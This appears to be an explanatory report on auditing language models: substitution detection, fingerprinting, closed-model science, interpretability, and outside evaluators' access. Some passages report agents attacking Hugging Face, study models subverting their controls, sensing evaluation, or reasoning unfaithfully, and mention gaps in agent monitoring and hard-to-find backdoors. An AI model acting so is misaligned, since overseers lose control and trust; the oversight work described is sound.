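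With 200 requests per audit, API-TAIL detected simulated services that sent 10% of requests to another model at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. Gao's test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison, after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. But with ordinary user settings, API-TAIL never detected that 10% of requests went to the previous version of Qwen when that version ran on the developer's own platform, though it usually did when another company hosted it.

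### Closed models have no reference copy

All these tests need answers from a genuine copy of the model. For a closed model, those answers can come only from the official API, so outsiders can test whether a reseller serves the same model as the developer, but they can't use these tests to check the developer itself.

Outsiders can use a model's outputs to check whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the real ones are unavailable. They tested 24 model offerings from three resellers with a fingerprinting program, which asks chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, Gemini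 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues say a fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution but not proof. They chose the resellers partly for their popularity, so the failure rate may not apply to others.

Customers of an official API can only check whether the service has changed since they last tested it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token many times and averages its log-probabilities. The test can detect one step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The algebra of the last layer can also suggest what kind of change occurred. In the toy model, if the scores for a prompt change but the third score is still the sum of the first two, W is probably the same, and the provider may have changed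 a hidden system prompt or an earlier layer.

A provider could let a trusted outsider check more than this by sharing part of the last layer. Most language models rescale their final activations to a fixed length before multiplying them by W. With this rescaling, the toy model's possible activations would form a circle, and its possible scores an ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2025 that each model has its own many-dimensional ellipse, which can be used to identify the model from the log-probabilities for a single token position. A regulator who was given the ellipse, but not the rest of the weights, could check that an output came from the model.

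This signature is hard to forge because the known way to find the ellipse from outputs takes time that grows with the sixth power of the hidden size. Researchers have done it for a model with a hidden size of 64, but a hidden size of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as much computation. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) describes another signature, which changes completely if anyone alters the weights.

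Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is running. In their test, it reduced a server's token output by less than 3% when many requests arrived at once. An evaluator could use these certificates to confirm that customers get the same weights the evaluator tested, but only if the provider agrees to install the system.

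### What memorised text reveals

Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, which can reveal what a company trained them on. In 2021 Carlini and other researchers found that GPT-2 could repeat hundreds of training passages word for word, including people's names and contact details. OpenAI had published that model's weights but not its training data. Li cites research finding that larger models tend to memorise more.

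Facts that a model has memorised can also be evidence of what was in its training data. Li regularly asks new models about Hackergame, a computer security contest at a Chinese university whose puzzles have odd titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified the contest but gave made-up titles. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real titles from the 2023 contest. Nobody could guess 19 such titles, so if the model had no access to a search engine, its training data almost certainly included a text that listed them.

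A model's outputs can show that a text was in its training data, but not that it was left out. GPT-4o's invented titles do not show that OpenAI excluded the contest, because a model forgets or never learns much of the text it is trained on, and a provider can filter out answers that repeat known texts. When a model recites a page of a novel, outsiders can't tell from the match whether it learned the page from the book, a pirated file or a fan's website, which an author may need to know. Membership inference is meant to detect training texts that a model does not repeat, but its results are much less certain.

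### Why this does not explain an answer

None of these findings shows how a model reached an answer. The two loan-assessing networks give the same answers, though only one favours citizens. They could also have the same hidden size, store the same obscure facts and have been trained on the same documents. An identity test could show that the bank always uses the same network, but not whether that network discriminates.

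The most serious challenge to this limit comes from research on log-probabilities. Someone who has recovered the last layer up to a transformation can work backwards from a new set of scores to the final activations, up to the same transformation. A simple probe can work nearly as well on these as on the original activations, because it can learn to account for the transformation. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that a probe given only the top 20 scores can do better than chance at identifying features of the input that the question did not ask about. The top scores from the last layer also contained about as much of this information as an equal number of scores from all the layers.

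An auditor with such scores might therefore discover that a loan model's final activations contain the applicant's citizenship, even though the model never mentions it. But like any other probe, this would not show that the network uses the information. Showing that requires changing the activations, which an auditor cannot do by reading outputs.

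## Can science rely on closed models, or on open ones in their place?

Researchers can use a closed model to show that something is possible, but rarely to reach a conclusion that others can check later. Open-weight models avoid most of this problem. The best of them are about three months behind the best closed models. Broad findings about their internals seem to carry over better than detailed ones.

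### Three problems with closed models

James Michaelov and colleagues sort the difficulties into three problems in their March 2026 paper, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* The versioning problem is that the model behind a name may change or disappear. The credit assignment problem, described earlier, is that a researcher can't tell which part of a service produced a result. The information restriction problem is that the service returns text, while many experiments need probabilities or activations.

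The third problem affects even simple tests. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's text is consistent with basic physics. She gives it a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something to use instead. A sensible model should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", although neither may be its first choice. The researcher can read off both probabilities if she has the weights. If she has only the model's text output, she could ask it which word makes more sense, but that tests whether the model can answer questions about sentences. Earlier research suggests that larger and more heavily fine-tuned models have an advantage on such questions, so the substitute test may make closed models look better than they are.

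The table shows which research aims each kind of model can serve, according to Michaelov and colleagues.

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if researchers can reduce the versioning problem | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if they can also reduce the credit assignment problem | Yes |
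| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if they can reduce all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internals | No | Sometimes, but they may also need the training data or code |

Closed models can serve the first two aims because the result doesn't depend on the model staying the same. If a model writes a correct mathematical proof, the proof remains correct after the company withdraws the model. A high score on a translation test shows that some system can translate that well and gives researchers a target for more open models.

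Michaelov and colleagues also accept studies of closed models as products. Hundreds of millions of people use these services, so a researcher who wants to know how chatbots affect their users should study the chatbots those people use. It is also worth knowing if a service gives dangerous advice even once, whether or not anyone can say which component was responsible.

For most other purposes, they advise researchers to use an open-weight model and reviewers to consider rejecting papers that use a closed one without justification. They say better reported performance doesn't justify choosing a closed model, because the comparisons suffer from the same three problems.

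This advice is sound for a single experiment on a single model, but it is too strict for a body of research. The experiments with planted hints, for example, found unfaithful reasoning in Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and a dozen open-weight models, so we can conclude that the problem is common without having the exact version of Claude that was tested. A result that appears across different models and versions can support a general claim, though a hospital still can't learn from it how its current version behaves.

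### When a model is withdrawn

Companies retire closed models because running old ones takes up hardware that could serve newer ones. *The ARRT of Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. OpenAI removed GPT-3.5-legacy on 11 May 2023, so anyone who had measured it in April could no longer repeat the experiment, and other researchers had to trust the published numbers. Even before a model is withdrawn, nobody can guarantee that an experiment on ChatGPT will give the same result later, as Zubiaga (2024) points out in *Natural language processing in the era of large language models*.

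A company could reduce the problem by letting researchers choose an exact version of a model, promising to keep it available for a reasonable period, and giving some assurance that it has not changed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all of this. La Malfa and colleagues warn that if old models stay available, attackers could keep using weaknesses that the company has fixed in newer ones. They suggest that companies could restrict old versions to vetted people, or let researchers register tests that the company would run at every update. These tests would produce a public record of how each update changed the model, but they would not help a researcher who thinks of a new test after the old model has been withdrawn.

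Open weights solve most of this, since a researcher can keep a copy. Results can still differ slightly between chips and software versions, so she also needs to record which ones she used.

### Did GPT-4 get worse at recognising primes?

A 2023 dispute shows how hard it can be to interpret a change in a closed model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March but only 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this a complete reversal in apparent accuracy.

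All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) therefore tested GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could tell whether a number was prime, and that OpenAI had changed only which answer the model guessed.

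They explained this by distinguishing a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gets most of its capabilities from its long first round of training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, and companies do it regularly. It can change how a model responds to a particular prompt without removing the underlying ability, so a different prompt may be enough to restore the old performance.

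Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is a weaker answer to the criticism than it appears, because the new composites were much easier than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor had used. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that called these numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts.

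GPT-4's written working doesn't show whether it actually tested a number for primality. When asked about 19,997, the March version listed every prime that could divide it, wrote that none did and correctly concluded that the number was prime. Chen and colleagues counted this as sound reasoning with the right steps, but Narayanan and Kapoor considered it a pretence because the text contains no division. The text would look the same whether the model did the divisions in its activations or guessed.

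Another test in the revised study gives a clearer answer. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because it gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short range, which is harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer.

| GPT-4's accuracy at counting happy numbers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
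|---|---|---|
| Without an instruction to work step by step | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| With the instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March version. With the instruction, the March version wrote an average of 2,164 characters and usually got the count right, while the June version wrote about 10 characters and usually got it wrong. The June version had mostly stopped following the instruction. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the model's behavior had changed, though the change was serious for anyone whose software relied on that prompt.

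#### What would have settled it

Secrecy didn't cause the first mistake, since anyone could have added composite numbers to the test and tried other prompts on the June version to see whether it would write out its working.

Log-probabilities would have let researchers separate the model's ability from its tendency to favor one answer. Suppose the June version gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 for every prime and 0.1 for every composite. At the low temperature that Chen and colleagues used, it would answer "no" almost every time and score about 50%. But a researcher with the probabilities could separate the primes from the composites perfectly with a cutoff of 0.2. If the probabilities were the same for both groups, the model could not tell them apart without writing more before answering.

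With the weights of both versions, a researcher could have run stronger tests. She could have started the June version's answer with the first line of a calculation and let the model continue. If it then counted happy numbers as accurately as the March version had, it would have shown that the ability was still there. She could also have run both versions without OpenAI's other software, to check whether the change was in the model or in a hidden instruction.

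None of this would have explained why the habit changed. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that one version might have been fine-tuned on more questions about primes and the other on more about composites, which only OpenAI's training records could confirm. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* (Willison, 2023), the programmer Simon Willison recalls thinking that the lack of release notes might be the bigger story. A note that the new version wrote shorter answers would have spared people a lot of trouble. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5 in the study, so nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 half of it.

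### How far behind are open-weight models?

If researchers are to study open-weight models in place of closed ones, the open models should be about as capable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests.

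On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had since reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights in early November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

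Other measurements suggest a longer delay for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of four months for general capability in the first part of 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the private tests may be the fairer measure. The Interconnects newsletter's author, who works on the OLMo models, also suspected that the index family Raschka used made open models look closer to the frontier than they were. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

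Waiting three months for a comparable open model matters little for research on how models work. Anthropic's most ambitious study of a model's internals in 2026 examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about ten months old when the study came out. By then outsiders could download more capable models. The delay matters much more to someone who needs to know whether a new closed model can carry out a cyberattack, because a similar open model may not be available until the danger has arrived.

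Size is often a greater obstacle than age. Kimi K3, the model that preceded K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). At 16 bits per weight, they fill 5.6 terabytes, so just holding them would take 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A small university laboratory can legally download such a model but can't run it. Meta's first 7-billion-weight Llama model needs only 28 gigabytes, even at 32 bits per weight.

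### What developers publish about their own models

Companies can examine their closed models from the inside, and Anthropic has published much of its work on Claude. In 2025 its researchers traced chains of intermediate steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first rewrote parts of the computation in terms of features that people could label, then estimated how strongly each feature affected later ones. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* highlights the finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. The researchers also found that when Claude added two numbers, its explanation had little to do with how it had reached the sum.

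*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes an attempt to translate activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model turns activations into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although it had not written this anywhere. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked such cases with other methods.

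#### The Jacobian lens

The study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a tiny change to the activations in one layer would change the network's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get one table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read the activations h in that layer, they computed

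lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the table of weights in the last layer, norm rescales the list, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the result are the words that these activations tend to make the model say, either immediately or later on. The logit lens uses the same formula without J, so it works poorly in earlier layers, where the network represents information differently.

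To check that the network uses what the lens finds, the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" in Claude's activations while it read a Spanish passage. Claude then said the passage was in French and gave the country's old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. This is good evidence that the network uses these activations to answer questions and reason, and that it handles fluent writing in some other way.

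The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. It can show that Claude has worked out an intermediate result, but not how Claude calculated it.

Anthropic does not expect a complete explanation soon. For years its interpretability team mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on uses that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. If that trend continues, people who can read only a model's text will miss more of its thinking, and outsiders will depend more on what the company reports about the model's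 internals.

### Have outsiders reproduced the findings?

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude itself because they don't have the weights. They can test the same methods on open-weight models, and Anthropic has made this easier by releasing code and trained tools for several of these models.

The best replication so far appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that his group confirmed the study's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The result is more convincing because Nanda works for a competitor of Anthropic and used a model from a third company. In *J-Space*, a writer on Hugging Face also reproduced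 a small example on an open model.

Nanda's group did find a difference between Claude and Qwen. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then use it to find "Paris". Or it might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city in a single step. In Claude's middle layers, swapping "France" for another country changed the answer much more effectively than swapping "Paris" for another city, which suggests two steps. In Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts Nanda examined. The models may therefore use different mechanisms for the same question, although he checked only a few prompts. He was convinced that models have some kind of working memory, but he doubted that every detail of the Claude study would hold for other models.

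Anthropic has continued this work on open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that fits a separate J to each group of similar activations and discards the groups that give poor readings. They released the code and a demonstration on Qwen. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, applied the Jacobian lens to the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers had largely given up on studying single neurons because each one responds to many unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what each neuron adds to the output, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Anyone can download Llama and check this result, but they can't do the same for a finding about Claude.

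### Do different models work in the same way?

There are reasons to expect open and closed models to be somewhat similar. Most language models learn the same task from overlapping text, and many use the same basic design. Nanda argues that a network is more efficient if it represents a concept such as "basketball" in one consistent way that many of its parts can use, much as programmers write one function and call it from many places. If so, networks that different companies train separately should each develop some kind of working memory that their parts share. The Jacobian lens works on both Claude and Qwen, which supports this.

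But two networks can both have a working memory and still use it differently on a given question. The strongest evidence comes from the study by Chlenski and colleagues described earlier, in which open and closed models often gave similar answers but relied on different sentences. Similarity between two models in one respect is therefore weak evidence that they are similar in another.

Secrecy makes it even harder to compare open models with closed ones. A researcher who wants an open model that resembles GPT-6 Astra doesn't know Astra's size, its training data or even whether it uses recurrent depth. She therefore can't choose the closest match, and if the open model works differently, she can't tell which difference between the two is responsible.

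Researchers can therefore reasonably develop a method on open models and expect it to work on a closed one, once someone with access has tried it. They can also treat a broad finding, such as the existence of a working memory, as likely to hold for similar models. An explanation of a single answer is much less likely to transfer. If an open model refuses a loan because it inferred that the applicant is not a citizen, that gives an auditor a hypothesis to test on the bank's closed model, but it isn't evidence that the bank's model did the same.

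### Shared access to large open models

Researchers who can't afford to run a large model can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation. It keeps open-weight models running on shared computers and lets researchers work with the models' internals for free.

A researcher writes a short program on her own computer with a tool called NNsight. The program specifies the prompt, the layer whose activations she wants and any changes to make to them. NNsight sends these instructions to the servers, which run the model, make the changes partway through the computation and return the numbers she asked for. She could do activation patching, for example, without storing the weights. Many people can share one running copy of the model, so each needs far less hardware. Michaelov and colleagues also mention a European counterpart, eDIF.

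NDIF removes much of the cost of studying large models, but it can offer only those whose weights are public. Researchers also depend on which models it keeps running. This is a milder form of the versioning problem, since anyone with enough hardware can still run a model the service has dropped.

Researchers need fully open models to study how training shaped a model. The main families are OLMo, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and SmolLM from the company Hugging Face. For example, a researcher can find the checkpoint at which one of these models first learned to add and see what text it had just been trained on. Some Pythia models also come in several versions that differ only in their random starting point and the order of the data, so researchers can check whether a mechanism appears in every version or only by chance.

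These models are much smaller than the leading ones. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights, less than 0.5% of Kimi K3's total. Models can gain abilities abruptly as they grow or as training continues, so a small model may lack the behaviour that a researcher wants to trace. If a larger open model has that behaviour, she can study its finished weights but not its complete training history.

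## How do outside evaluators get access, and what may they publish?

Outside evaluators mostly get access to closed models by agreement with the company, which decides what they can examine and often has a say in what they publish. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some evaluators much deeper access than before, though two of the groups working with OpenAI say their access is less than they need or less than the company promised. Governments can sometimes demand access, but the public may not learn what they find.

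### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. A company may provide plenty of one and little of another, so describing access as "black-box" or "white-box" doesn't show how thorough an evaluation could be. In January 2026 they combined the three into access levels, each including everything in the level below.

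| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs and outputs, reasoning text, versions without safety training, and the option to switch off safety filters | System prompt, outline of the training data, brief statements about internal tests, and how well the safety filters work | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| 2 | Log-probabilities, sampling controls, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Settings and tools of the deployed system, and how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
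| 3 | Activations, gradients, and fine-tuning with a loss function that the evaluator writes | Detailed breakdown of the training data, and full reports of internal tests | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Even level 1 gives evaluators much more access than ordinary customers get. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, evaluators need to know whether it lacks the information or has only been trained to refuse. Testing a version without safety training can help them find out.

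Evaluators need time to read any extra information they are given. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because one response with log-probabilities can replace thousands of samples. But information about a model cannot replace access to it. Charnock and colleagues expect some backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger) to be very hard to find through black-box tests, even for someone who has the whole training set.

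The last column of the table refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to bring in independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The evaluators must get "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but it doesn't specify the kind of access. It refers instead to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

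These terms depend heavily on what companies already do. If no company gives outsiders log-probabilities, a company that withholds them can still say it follows best practice. Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the Code based on their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

Companies have often given evaluators less time than level 1 requires. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A year later, Apollo had a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Code, since other evaluators may have had longer. But Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed, so they may find only the obvious problems.

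Longer evaluations take more of the company's staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets. They could repeat the most important tests on the final version.

### The promises of September 2026

External evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers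 every use. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound, because testing a finished model can't show whether anyone was monitoring it during training.

The attack also put pressure on the companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised something similar on 12 September. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea.

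On 18 September a coalition of evaluation organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. They asked companies to choose evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the company, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. They also asked each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who assess the same risks, and to be free to publish their findings and evidence with only limited redactions.

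Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator shows how hard it is to meet the condition on independence. It chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the work and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. The letter doesn't rule out all payment, but the condition against other significant business is hard to reconcile with the partnership that Accenture and Anthropic had announced in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses.

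OpenAI published its own principles for assessors a few days after the letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often give companies this time because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. The case for delay is weaker when an evaluator concludes that a company's safety tests are poor, since that finding is much less useful to attackers.

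### Who controls the report?

OpenAI's earlier contracts required outside evaluators to get written approval before they published anything, according to extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The contracts also treated all results from unreleased models, and the contract terms themselves, as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators did publish their work. The extracts don't show that OpenAI ever blocked an unwelcome finding, but an evaluator bound by these terms could not have told the public if OpenAI had.

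Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators more freedom in September 2026. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

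Another person told Reuters that what a company considers a trade secret can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, companies don't tell rivals how much compute they used in training, but evaluators could use that figure to judge how much more capable a model may be than its predecessor. If the company removes the figure, readers may see the evaluator's conclusion without the evidence for it.

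According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods and findings and decide what to publish. It can review and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

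These replies confirm part of the story. Anthropic does keep the right to approve some reports, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. OpenAI's reply describes a looser rule than the one in its 2025 contracts. Stan adds that Reuters saw a contract that lets evaluators publish even confidential details without the company's consent. So evaluators can negotiate better terms with at least some companies.

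Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Its terms didn't prevent METR from publishing uncomfortable conclusions in a November report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI by itself.

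METR also worked with OpenAI, and three weeks of deep access allowed it to report in October that the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents had gaps.

### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for the others. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work.

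Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It published the terms of the review in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares the open letter's requests with the terms Transluce and Apollo have disclosed.

| What the letter asks for | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The same access as senior employees who assess the same risks | Transluce gets a handful of models with their reasoning text, selected tests and many old transcripts, and can ask for more |
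| Candid, private conversations with relevant staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list |
| Redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information" |
| Public release of findings and evidence | Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
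| Unfiltered communication with the board | Transluce's full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| No payment that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs |

The rule about internal models is probably the most serious restriction. An important reason to embed evaluators is to catch dangers before a model is released, and Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use. If Transluce finds a problem in such a model, the board committee will learn about it, but the public won't.

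Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo has the system's records, it can check them and publish the result. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also lets it keep a true claim out of the report when Apollo can't verify it.

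Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four groups assessing OpenAI had a very narrow scope and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

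Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, so the pilots do not yet fulfil Altman's promise. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the Accord as a pledge to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, which would be much easier to fulfil than Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

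#### The December dispute with Apollo

Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope of Apollo's pilot. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

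OpenAI's announcement in November described a broader project. Apollo was to assess four claims in two stages: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal such attempts. OpenAI promised access to several models for the first stage alone. If Meinke is right, Apollo can't properly assess the claim about internal use, because records from one part of one model's training don't show what models did after employees started using them. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. They know about the disagreement because Apollo had secured the right to publicly discuss the limits on its work.

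### Deeper access without handing over the model

Companies can let evaluators study a model's internals without giving them a copy of the weights. The four main ways to do this all protect the company, but they differ in what the evaluator can be sure of.

A research API works like an ordinary API but accepts more kinds of request. An evaluator can ask for log-probabilities or activations, or submit data for fine-tuning, and the company's servers run the request and return the results. The weights stay on the company's machines, and the company can record every request and close the account after an agreed period. However, the company has to build and run the interface, and a large number of detailed results could still reveal some of the model's design. The evaluator also has to trust that the servers are running the right model. NDIF offers researchers something similar for open-weight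 models. Companies have offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities for closed models this way, but Charnock and colleagues found no case before January 2026 of outside evaluators trying full white-box access to one.

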